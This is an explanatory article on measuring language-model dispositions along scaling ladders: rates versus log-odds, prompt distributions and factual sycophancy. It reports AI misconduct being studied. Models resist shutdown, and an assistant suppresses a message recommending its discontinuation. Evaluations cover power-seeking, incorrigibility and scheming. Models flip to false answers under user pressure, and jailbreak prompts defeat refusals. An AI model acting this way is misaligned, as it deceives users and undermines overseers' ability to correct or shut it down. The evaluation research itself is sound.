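# Measuring the behavioral dispositions of language models for scaling laws

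## Scaling laws, dispositions and how behavior is read from a model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow in a very large body of text. Researchers usually measure its error by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, averaged over a test text. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a quantity such as loss from model size, training data or compute. Researchers fit the formula to results from a model ladder, which is a set of models built by one recipe at increasing sizes or amounts of compute. They then use it to estimate the same quantity for a larger model before training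 it.

The commonest form is a power law, which Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, write as

E(F) = αF^(−β)

Here E is the error and F the scale, for instance the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) spent on training. The constant α sets the level of the error and β the rate at which it falls. Held and colleagues trained 255 models on budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. On one of their three training corpora, the loss on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, fell from 2.45 at the smallest budget to 1.56 at the largest. The base-10 logarithm of 2.45/1.56 is 0.196, and the budgets are two powers of ten apart, so β is about 0.098. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.098), or about 0.80, and the formula predicts a loss of about 1.24 at 10^21 FLOPs. On logarithmic axes, the law is a straight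 line of slope −β. Any two points lie on a line, so the evidence for the law has to come from the budgets in between and from predictions that hold up outside the fitted range. Held and colleagues regard such fits as empirical diagnostics, not fundamental laws.

Loss is unusually well suited to scaling laws. It is continuous, so a small improvement in the model's probabilities produces a small improvement in the loss. It has a value on every token, so a long test text yields many measurements, and nobody has to decide what counts as a good answer. Because every model is tested on the same text, differences in loss come from the models. Accuracy counts answers only as right or wrong, and threshold effects can make it look erratic on the same ladder of models.

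Still, people rarely care about loss for its own sake. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) tested whether loss on the correct answer predicted accuracy on 24 psychological experiments. An S-shaped curve through the loss values explained more than 40% of the variation in accuracy for 15 experiments, but did not reach even this modest threshold for the other nine.

### Dispositions and capabilities

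A disposition is a model's systematic tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as agreeing with whatever the user says. Many papers, including *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026), call this a "propensity." A capability is what a model can do at full effort. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes what a subject can do from what it tends to do.

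*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a work-in-progress post from early 2024, makes nearly the same distinction. Capability evaluations concern what a model can do, and propensity evaluations concern which kinds of behavior it prioritizes over others. The post considers actions and leaves motives aside, which is useful because researchers can count how often a model flatters its users without settling whether it has motives. One of its examples comes from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems. GPT-3.5 was capable of producing harmful text, since users could get it to do so with prompts designed to defeat its refusals. Under ordinary conditions, however, it had a disposition not to use that capability and usually declined such requests.

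In practice the two are entangled, and the post calls the degree of entanglement capability-dependence. Truthfulness depends heavily on capability, because a model has to know the truth before it can state it. Honesty, which means expressing what the model itself takes to be true, depends on it much less. If every model on a ladder is equally honest, the larger ones will still do better on a truthfulness test because they know more, and anyone who labels the resulting curve "honesty" will report a trend that does not exist. The post describes its sorting of particular dispositions into high and low dependence as largely speculative, but the problem does not depend on the details of the sorting.

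Dispositions have no ready-made correct answer comparable to the next token used to compute loss. Capability tests can reuse questions and answer keys from school exams, but there are no widely used honesty exams for humans to draw on. Test designers have to decide which behaviors count as instances of the disposition, usually by judgment, and choose the situations in which to test for it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that current propensity scores tend to reduce behavior to a single rate, which then depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark. If the situations also vary in difficulty, the rate reflects ability or refusal training as well as tendency.

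It may even be unclear whether more or less of a disposition is better. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious agent and a reckless one both choose badly, and more risk aversion is neither better nor worse in itself.

Test conditions are also less tightly controlled for dispositions than for capabilities. Capability testers usually try to get a model's best performance, which narrows the conditions, while disposition testers mostly observe the model as it is. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* offers this looser control as one possible reason why scaling laws for dispositions were so scarce at the time, alongside the simpler explanation that few people had looked for them.

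### Base and instruction-tuned models

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as a worksheet would. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and act as an assistant, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Most worries about dispositions concern instruction-tuned models, but the best-controlled ladders, including the one Held and colleagues trained, often consist of base models. A trend found in base models may not persist after the later training.

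Base and instruction-tuned models also need different prompts. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 models of 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They ended the prompt with an unfinished sentence ("the correct answer is:") for base models and with a direct question for instruction-tuned ones. They also scored the same questions by turning each answer option into a statement and checking which statement the model gave the highest probability.

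Accuracy from ranking statements rose slowly with model size, and instruction tuning hardly affected it. Accuracy from prompting was often lower in small models, but it rose steeply and overtook accuracy from ranking. This happened at smaller sizes in instruction-tuned models. The questions mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, so the result is not directly about dispositions. But it shows that how behavior is read from a model can change the shape of a scaling curve, even with the same models and questions.

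### Three ways of reading behavior

The method that takes the least compute is to write out a fixed set of answers and look up the probability the model assigns to each, which requires no sampling. If a model assigns 0.30 to "Yes" and 0.20 to "No", with the rest spread over other continuations, dividing 0.30 by the two answers' total of 0.50 gives a score of 0.60 for "Yes". The score is continuous, like loss, and the method works on base models that cannot hold a conversation.

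It does depend on what exactly one scores. The same answer can take several wordings, which split the probability between them. Held and colleagues compared three formats on MMLU:

| What the prompt shows | What is scored | Variance explained by scale | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options | Letter only | 28% | 82.0% |
| Question only | Text of the option | 68% | 57.7% |
| Question and options | Letter and text together | 61% | 81.3% |

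They adopted the last format, which loses little accuracy and keeps most of the smoothness. More generally, whether the model sees the options seems to matter a good deal. As a control, Bondielli and colleagues scored options in the context of the original question. Those scores scaled much as prompted answers did, and only the scores for free-standing statements scaled differently.

Companies that host models do not always release token probabilities, and many behaviors do not fit into a list of options. In these cases, one can sample many answers to the same prompt x and use the fraction that show the behavior to estimate p(x), the chance that a sampled answer shows it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which compares models with human decision-makers, estimated choice probabilities this way because the hosted models did not consistently supply them. The standard error of the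 estimate is the square root of p(1−p)/n for n samples, so for a true probability of 0.3 it is about 0.14 after ten samples and 0.05 after a hundred.

Researchers then score the samples. When answers have a set form, a rule is enough. Bondielli and colleagues, for example, used pattern matching to extract the chosen option from each reply. For open-ended answers, researchers generally use a judge model, a second language model with written scoring instructions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a template that gives the judge a trait and a response and tells it to return only a number, or the word REFUSAL if the tested model clearly declined to answer.

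The separate code for refusals is useful because counting a refusal as absence of the trait makes a model that refuses more appear to have less of it. Another option is to drop refusals. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) found that models often refused to say whether they agreed with a statement, and discarded every statement that did not get a valid response from all the versions being compared. This keeps the comparison fair, but the remaining statements may well be the blander ones.

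Both methods record what a model says in reply to a prompt. To find out what it does during a task, researchers have to run it on the task and read the log of its actions. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks three times each, for a total of 4,644 runs. The models could search the web, run code and question a simulated user. One such task is a request for help limiting a child's tablet use. One agent asks which device the child has, while another gives instructions for several devices without asking.

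A judge model labeled each run on 23 aspects of behavior, such as when the agent asks questions or how it handles conflicting requirements. It was not told which system had produced the log. Its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators in 83.5% of the 364 cases that had one. That is good enough to compare models that differ clearly, but a scaling study needs more care because a trend of a few percentage points could come from judge errors that vary with the style of larger and smaller models. Action logs are also expensive, and they provide little information about the smallest models, which may be unable to complete the task.

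### The model-written evaluations

Much of the existing work on scaling and dispositions builds on a collection of test questions that Perez, Ringer and colleagues published in 2022 in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used language models to write the questions. The collection includes 154 datasets on behaviors relevant to AI risk, such as a desire for power and resistance to being shut down. Each question comes with an answer that matches the behavior, and a model's score is how strongly it favors the matching answers.

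For each persona, the collection has 500 statements that the persona would agree with and 500 that it would reject. The two sets are the same size so that a model that answers "Yes" to everything matches the persona on only half the statements. The format suits scaling studies because it yields a probability from any model, however small.

Held and colleagues still used the collection in 2025. They grouped 28 of the behaviors into five clusters and recorded the average probability their models gave to the matching answers. Agreement with statements about self-improvement, influence and self-replication rose with compute. Agreement with statements about scheming stayed almost flat. For incorrigibility (resistance to correction or shutdown), agreement was flat or fell by at most 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, which is less than one point over the hundredfold range of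 the ladder. These measurements show which statements are likely under a base model, but they don't establish what an assistant would do.

The quality of the questions is a more basic worry. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* lists strange artifacts, hints in the answer choices, differences in formatting, and items with the question or the options missing. Hints are a particular problem for a scaling study because larger models are probably better at picking them up, which would make the curve rise even if the disposition stayed the same. The collection's most disputed curve, which shows sycophancy growing with model size, has also drawn separate objections.

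Newer collections still have this problem. Romero and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 8,376 forced-choice items on 28 propensities, each item aimed at a specified range of the propensity. A second model rated the items without seeing the intended ranges. Its ratings matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The items are therefore roughly on target, but an item's label is weak evidence of what the item measures.

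To put a disposition on a scaling curve, a researcher first chooses the quantity to predict and whether to express it as a plain rate or as log-odds, a transformed rate with no upper or lower limit. The next step is to account for variation that has little to do with model size, such as variation from prompt wording, repeated samples, changes of situation, incentives, and signs that a test is under way. The researcher then has to separate models' stated values from their behavior, honesty from knowledge, and the pursuit of a goal from the ability to reach it. After that, it makes sense to combine many items into one estimate, deal with behaviors too rare for ordinary sampling, and fit the curve and check it.

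## Choosing the quantity to be predicted

Loss is a single number for each model, but a disposition has a separate p(x) for every prompt x the model might receive. A researcher has to condense these values into one number before plotting the disposition against model size. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can rank two models differently.

### Two models with the same rate

Suppose model A shows a behavior with probability 0.10 on every prompt, while model B always shows it on a tenth of prompts and never on the rest. Both have an overall rate of 10%. If a researcher samples 20 answers per prompt and counts the prompts on which the behavior appears at least once, the count will be about 88% of prompts for model A (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88) and 10% for model B. Taking more samples would not change model B's figure.

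Model B's developers can look for what the bad prompts have in common and train the model on similar prompts, but Model A has no such pattern.

Real models seem to fall between A and B. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) sampled a Qwen model's answers to the 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark. The share of unsafe answers was 7.50% with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. That number would have risen from about 1,840 to practically all 5,694 for a model like A, with p(x) = 0.075 everywhere, and stayed at about 430 for a model like B.

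The share of prompts with at least one occurrence depends on the number of samples per prompt. With one sample it equals the rate, and with very many it approaches the share of prompts on which the behavior is possible. If model A's probability were 0.08, it would look better than B after one answer per prompt (8% against 10%) and worse after two (about 15% against 10%). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found a similar reversal on 313 harmful requests. A Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than a Qwen model did until the number of samples per request passed 1,000. Anyone who plots this share should at least use the same number of samples per prompt for every model.

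### Five candidates

In the table below, E[...] means an average over the prompt distribution, the population of prompts and situations the researcher has chosen.

| Quantity | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | E[p(x)] | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean log-odds | E[ln(p(x)/(1 − p(x)))] | −2.2 | Undefined |
| Spread across prompts | Standard deviation of p(x) | 0 | 0.30 |
| Effect of one feature | E[p(x with the feature) − p(x without it)] | 0 | Depends on the feature |
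| High quantile | Q(n), the value that only the top 1/n of prompts reach | 0.10 for n = 100 | 1 for n = 100 |

The mean rate is the expected share of answers that show the behavior, and for some purposes it is enough. If every user sends a fresh prompt from the same distribution and receives one answer, the chance of at least one occurrence in n queries is 1 − 0.9^n for both model A and model B. The rate is misleading when someone uses it to describe individual prompts or applies it to a different population of prompts.

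Mean log-odds measures the strength of the model's tendency toward the behavior on a typical prompt. On this scale, a rise in probability from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from 33% to 50%. The mean is misleading when many prompts have probabilities close to 0 or 1, because those prompts dominate the average and ordinary sampling cannot estimate their probabilities well.

The spread of p(x) shows whether one number describes the model fairly across situations. It is separate from error-incoherence, which concerns variation between samples. The spread is hard to interpret mainly because the variance of p(x) cannot exceed R(1 − R), where R is the rate. If the rate falls from 50% to 1% along a ladder, the largest possible standard deviation falls from 0.50 to about 0.10, so a shrinking spread may be only weak evidence of greater consistency. Sampling noise, by contrast, inflates the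 measured spread. With 20 answers per prompt, model A's observed fractions would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 even though its p(x) never varies.

A large spread shows that something in the prompts matters, but not what. To find out, a researcher can change one feature of the situation, leave the rest alone and measure the change in p(x). *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) argues that such changes are better than absolute rates for telling explanations apart. Suppose a model resists shutdown in a scenario that researchers built to provoke resistance. The model may have a general tendency toward self-preservation, or the scenario may be so finely tuned that it could push a model into almost anything. The rate of resistance is compatible with both explanations. Varying whether the model is under threat, and measuring how much a given behavior changes, helps to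 distinguish them.

They varied 12 features independently across 11 test environments and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. In one environment, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and has the chance to suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. They then fitted the formula

log-odds of the unsanctioned action = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is a baseline, which they fitted separately for each pair of model and environment when they pooled the data, and cᵢ is the effect of feature Fᵢ. They found some evidence that more capable models respond more strongly to a conflict between their goals and those of humans, though models varied considerably. A plot of overall rates could easily hide a trend like this.

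An effect does not measure how common the behavior is, and an average effect can be near zero because opposite effects in different situations cancel out. A measured effect can also result from how researchers built the test. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in their first versions and had to revise the environments until some appeared. They call the risk this creates circular analysis. Suppose a researcher tries 50 wordings of a threatening scenario, each with a true rate of 2%, and samples 20 answers from each. There is about a 95% chance that at least one wording shows a rate of 10% or more by luck. If the researcher keeps that wording, removes the threat and samples again, the rate will probably fall back toward 2% even if the threat has no effect, and the threat will appear to have caused the difference. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues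 tested their revisions on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

A high quantile is useful when the concern is the worst prompt the model will meet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has p(x) = 0.5 and all others have 0. A test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing every such prompt and measuring a rate of zero. A deployment with a million queries would include about 100 such prompts and produce the behavior about 50 times. Here Q(10,000) is 0.5, which reveals the problem much more clearly than the average rate of 0.005%. However, a few extreme prompts determine the estimate, so it is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test set. It also provides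 very little information about ordinary use.

### Why the prompt distribution belongs in the definition

All five quantities depend on the prompt distribution. Consider a small and a large model that sometimes agree with a user's false statement. When the user claims to be an expert, the small model agrees 40% of the time and the large one 20%. When the user makes no such claim, the figures are 5% and 15%. The trend with size then depends on the benchmark's mix:

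| Share of prompts with a claimed expert | Small model | Large model | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 22.5% | 17.5% | Falls |
| One third | 16.7% | 16.7% | Flat |
| One tenth | 8.5% | 15.5% | Rises |

The models are the same in every row, so the claim that "sycophancy rises with model size" is incomplete unless it specifies the population of prompts. Adding new questions to a benchmark can change which disposition it measures, even if every new question is good.

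*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* suggests weighting each scenario by how likely it is to occur and reporting the variance across scenarios. If the variance is high, the post recommends splitting the disposition into conditional ones that vary less. In the example, this gives a falling curve for claimed experts and a rising curve for everyone else. Two curves are less convenient than one, but unlike a single curve, they still hold when the proportion of claimed experts changes.

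Weighting situations by their likelihood makes sense for a forecast, but the right weights are hard to find. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They note that data from a beta test can partly close the gap between the two but does not account for changes in use over time. The test may also omit some situations altogether, and reweighting cannot correct for that. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that many tests have the model say what it would do and rarely put it in a situation where its choice has consequences.

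A further problem for scaling studies is that most models on a scaling ladder are never deployed, so they have no natural population of users. The best option is probably to use one fixed set of prompts for all of them. The measured trend then applies to that set, and it takes little extra work to test how well the trend generalizes by using a second set with a different mix of prompts.

### The person-situation debate

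Psychologists have met the same problem in people. If conscientiousness is a trait, the most conscientious child in the classroom should also be among the most conscientious on the playground. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) recounts an early test of this idea, published in 1929, in which Theodore Newcomb recorded how extraverted 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. The average correlation between situations was only about 0.14.

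Walter Mischel reviewed such findings in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* and concluded that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places. Fleeson reports in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that the correlations in that review were no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. Many psychologists read the book as an attack on the whole idea of personality, but Mischel says they misread it. For language models, the low correlations imply that a rate measured in one type of situation may poorly predict the rate in another. Before fitting a curve to a single rate, a researcher should check whether the models rank in roughly the same order across types of situation.

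The most common response to the book was to average each person's behavior over many situations. A standard formula, the Spearman-Brown formula, shows why this works. If behavior in any two situations correlates at r, then averages over two separate sets of k situations correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With Newcomb's r of 0.14 and k = 21, the reliability of the average is about 0.77. Averages can thus be quite reliable even when behavior in one situation poorly predicts behavior in another.

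Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, accept that averages are useful but object that averaging discards information, which they compare to studying climate and ignoring weather. Their evidence comes from another summer camp, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded behavior in five types of situation, such as being teased by a peer or warned by an adult. The researchers measured each child's behavior relative to what was normal in that situation, to remove the effect of some situations provoking everyone. One child was unusually aggressive when warned by an adult, and another when a peer made a friendly approach. Each child's pattern across situations was partly stable. The patterns from two separate sets of occasions correlated at 0.47 on average for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and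 0.19 for prosocial talk. These correlations would be expected to be near zero if traits were only average levels.

These correlations are modest, especially the last two, but they show that part of the variation between situations is characteristic of the person. Mischel and Shoda call these patterns if-then profiles, in which a child does X if the situation is A but Y if it is B. For a language model, we could similarly measure a separate rate for each type of situation, or the effect of a feature of the situation, and give each its own scaling curve. The types have to be well chosen. Mischel and Shoda grouped occasions by features such as praise or provocation rather than by place or activity, because people may respond quite differently to two events in the same dining hall. Sorting prompts by subject matter could fail for the same reason if the model's behavior depends on whether the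 user pushes back.

Fleeson's answer, first proposed in 2001, is to treat a trait as a distribution of momentary behaviors. In studies of this kind, participants carry a device for a few weeks and rate their behavior several times a day, for instance how extraverted they are being. A typical person's behavior varied more between occasions than average behavior varied between people. But people's averages in one week correlated at around 0.9 with their averages in another. Fleeson concludes that both sides were right, since traits predict averages well and single moments badly. On this view, it is legitimate to predict the mean rate, provided that it covers many situations and is reported with the spread.

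Recent work on language models borrows from this literature. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes behavior as

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is a stable level, s(X) the response to situation X, and ε noise. Language models are easier to study in these terms than people are. A researcher can give a model the same prompt a thousand times with no memory of the earlier attempts, which separates ε from s(X). It is less clear how to interpret the situational part. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) asks whether variation in agents with an assigned personality is a lack of consistency or a sensitivity to context like that of humans. *Personas Are Not People* cites a study in which models playing personas failed to follow the context-driven changes that people show. Both papers concern assigned characters, so they are weak evidence about how much an ordinary assistant's dispositions depend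 on the situation.

### Matching the quantity to the purpose

The debate suggests that the choice of quantity should depend on what the curve is for. Averaging over situations works for forecasting how many times a behavior will occur in total. But it removes the differences between situations, and a theory of generalization has to account for those differences because it is a claim about which new situations a trained behavior will carry over to.

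| Purpose | Quantity | Prompt distribution | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models on a ladder | Mean rate or mean log-odds, with the spread; separate curves if the spread is large | One fixed set for all models | A different mix reverses the trend |
| Forecasting how often a behavior will occur in deployment | Mean rate | Weighted to match expected use | Use changes after the test |
| Forecasting the worst prompts in deployment | High quantile | A random sample of expected use | A few extreme prompts decide the estimate |
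| Testing a theory of generalization | Effect of one feature in each type of situation | Features varied independently | Researchers tune the scenario until the behavior appears |

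## Choosing between rates and log-odds

A rate that rises from 1% to 2% has doubled, while a rate that rises from 50% to 51% has barely moved, yet both gain one percentage point. Log-odds distinguish the two changes. The odds of a behavior with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

An increase in the rate from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70, while an increase from 50% to 51% raises them by 0.04. Log-odds are symmetric around 50%, so changes near 100% also count for more. An increase from 96% to 98% raises them by 0.71, because the share of answers without the behavior halves. Järviniemi and colleagues chose log-odds for their regression partly for this reason.

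### Floors and ceilings

A rate cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, so a steady influence has to produce smaller changes in the rate near those limits. Suppose each model on a ladder is four times the size of the one before, and each step adds 1.5 to the log-odds of some behavior:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Rate | 0.2% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 18% | 50% | 82% |

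A researcher who tests only the first three models sees the rate rise by less than five points and may conclude that size hardly matters. The next three models add 77 points. Nothing special happens at the fourth model, and the researcher could have anticipated the rise from the log-odds of the first three. Near the ceiling, the rate makes a disposition that is still strengthening seem to have leveled off.

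The log-odds of a real disposition do not necessarily change linearly with the logarithm of model size. But there is some reason to expect influences on behavior to add together in log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that prompt examples and direct changes to a model's internal activations had roughly additive effects in log-odds, and that these effects appeared as sudden shifts in probability.

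### The emergence dispute

Around 2022, several researchers reported "emergent abilities," which small models seemed to lack and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If each token is independently right with probability q, accuracy is q^5. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

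In arithmetic tests of GPT-3 models, accuracy on long answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test problems, even the small models had accuracy above chance, so some of the apparent zeros were due to small samples. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability.

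The same problem arises in measuring dispositions whenever a test counts a behavior only after several steps. If an agent must find, copy and send a document to leak it, small changes in the chance of each step can produce a large change in the rate of leaks.

Later work suggests that thresholds in the scoring don't fully explain sudden jumps in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 paper that followed models through training, found that performance on two exam benchmarks began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This held for accuracy and for two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, likewise lists modular arithmetic among the tasks on which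 performance still jumps when the metric is changed.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that random variation between training runs can make a capability seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. The researchers reset the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 80 times with different random numbers, and continued training each copy on the same data. With a suitable mix of data, the copies fell into two groups. One had near-zero accuracy on MMLU because its models had not learned the answer format, and the other did at least as well as guessing. The groups remained distinct when the researchers used a continuous loss. If the chance of landing in the better group rises gradually with size, a ladder with one run per size can still show a sudden jump, and no transformation of the score will remove it. Whether dispositions split this way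 is an open question, but repeating at least one size with several random seeds would be a reasonable check.

Any score that compares a true answer with a specific false one also depends on how much probability the model gives the false one, even if the score is continuous. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if it spreads the rest evenly over three wrong options, and wrong if it puts the rest on one of them. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how each step in calculating accuracy affects its correlation with compute on multiple-choice benchmarks. On one benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total probability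 of the available options reduced that share to about 40%, and converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlations further.

In practice, a smooth metric helps but does not guarantee predictable scaling. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. By contrast, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a large experiment in which likelihood-based metrics made five benchmarks over 80% predictable from runs with 0.01% of the target compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics can reduce irregular scaling but cannot eliminate it.

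A smooth metric can also improve long before behavior does. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found that the log-probability of correct answers passed the midpoint of its improvement 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached its threshold. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically still between 0 and 15%.

### Truth margins under pressure

That evidence concerns capabilities. The most detailed comparison of the two scales for a disposition is in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, by De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026). They studied when a model abandons a correct answer because someone pushes for a false one. They tested 56 open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters.

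Each prompt contained a question and two options, the true answer a and a plausible false answer b. The researchers kept an item for a given model only if the model preferred the true answer under a neutral prompt. They also required at least one correct answer in 20 free-form attempts, so that a change of answer would reflect pressure and not ignorance, a separation that honesty benchmarks also need. They then computed

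S = ln P(a) − ln P(b)

averaged over both orders of the options. If we consider only these two answers, S is the log-odds of the true one. Its value under the neutral prompt, S₀, is the truth margin. A manipulation changes it by ΔS, and the model flips to the false answer only if the push toward that answer, −ΔS, is larger than S₀. With a truth margin of 2, the model gives the true answer 88% of the probability shared by the two options. A push of 1.5 reduces this to 62%, which is not a flip, while a push of 2.5 reduces it to 38%, which is.

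Eight of the 13 manipulations endorsed the false answer. The other five were controls that added social context without endorsing anything, such as stating that the user was a professor.

| Manipulation | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Argument from an expert | 0.55 |
| Testimonial from a random person | 0.46 |
| Majority opinion | 0.21 |
| User's own belief, at four rising levels of certainty | 0.17, 0.24, 0.34, 0.47 |
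| Bribe for the false answer | 0.33 |
| Each of the five controls | Below 0.01 |

De Marez and colleagues observe that each increase in the user's certainty adds more to the flip rate than the one before. The rate rises by 0.07, 0.10 and then 0.13, so the last rise is nearly twice the first. In log-odds, the rises are 0.43, 0.49 and 0.54, which are closer to equal. Most of the apparent acceleration occurs because the same change in log-odds changes a rate less when the rate is near zero.

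To study the effect of size, they took each model's flip rate under its most damaging manipulation and regressed the logit of that rate on the logarithm of the parameter count. The other predictors were instruction tuning, its interaction with size, and model family. The regression explained about 59% of the variation between models (95% interval 39% to 78%). Size and its interaction with tuning together accounted for roughly 63% of the explained variation.

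The interaction between tuning and size matters because tuning had opposite effects at different sizes. The instruction-tuned model was more robust than its base model in 17 of 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Below 7 billion parameters, tuning raised the worst-case flip rate by a median of 0.42 where it hurt and lowered it by only 0.09 where it helped.

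### A flat rate and a rising margin

The choice between rates and log-odds matters most for the base models. When the researchers compared the smallest and largest base models of each family on the same items, the larger model had the higher margin under pressure in 81% of the paired observations. But the base models' flip rate had no significant correlation with the logarithm of size in any quarter of the items, ranked by truth margin. The flip rate alone would suggest that scaling does not make a base model more resistant to pressure.

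Five invented items show how both results can hold. These are the margins after a manipulation, where a negative value is a flip:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | −6 | −4 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 60% |
| Large model | −4 | −2 | −0.5 | 3 | 5 | 60% |

The large model is closer to the truth on every item, but no item's log-odds cross zero. If the improvement continued, item 3 would soon cross and the flip rate would start to fall, but a researcher who had recorded only flips would have no warning of this change.

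In the real data, the median truth margin rose by 2.88 between the smallest and largest base models, but the response to pressure became slightly worse, by a median of 0.85. Scaling made some items more sensitive to pressure and others less. It prevented 716 flips and caused 129 new ones, so the flip rate fell on these matched items. The flat correlation comes from a broader comparison, in which each model has its own set of retained items. Larger models probably retain some harder questions that smaller models failed, which could hide part of the improvement. The flat correlation therefore doesn't show that size has no effect on flips in base models.

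For instruction-tuned models, both scales show the same trend with size. The larger model had the higher margin under pressure on 94% of paired observations, and the flip rate fell clearly with size in every quarter of the items. De Marez and colleagues also simulated base and tuned models with the same average truth margin and the same average response to pressure. The share of variation explained by the interaction between size and tuning fell by about 80%, so differences in these two averages account for most of the interaction.

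### Distortions in log-odds

Log-odds can also distort comparisons between models. When De Marez and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, tuning raised the truth margin by a median of 10.75, which multiplies the odds of the true answer by more than 40,000. Tuned models also seemed more sensitive to pressure, which moved their margins 2.67 further toward the false answer than it moved those of base models. But the tuned models' margins were also spread 3.9 times as widely, so the larger shift may not mean greater sensitivity.

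Suppose we multiply all of a model's margins by 3.9. An item with a truth margin of 2 and a push of 1 now has a margin of 7.8 and a push of 3.9. The more likely answer to each item is the same as before, both with and without pressure, but the model's raw sensitivity has almost quadrupled. Lowering the sampling temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, can produce this effect without any training. Halving the temperature doubles every margin between single-token answers.

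To correct for this, the researchers divided each shift by the standard deviation of the model's own truth margins. The difference in sensitivity then changed sign, to 0.15 standard deviations in favor of tuned models, but the 95% interval from resampling model pairs was −0.19 to +0.49, so there was no detectable difference. The gain in truth margin remained after the same correction, at 1.10 standard deviations.

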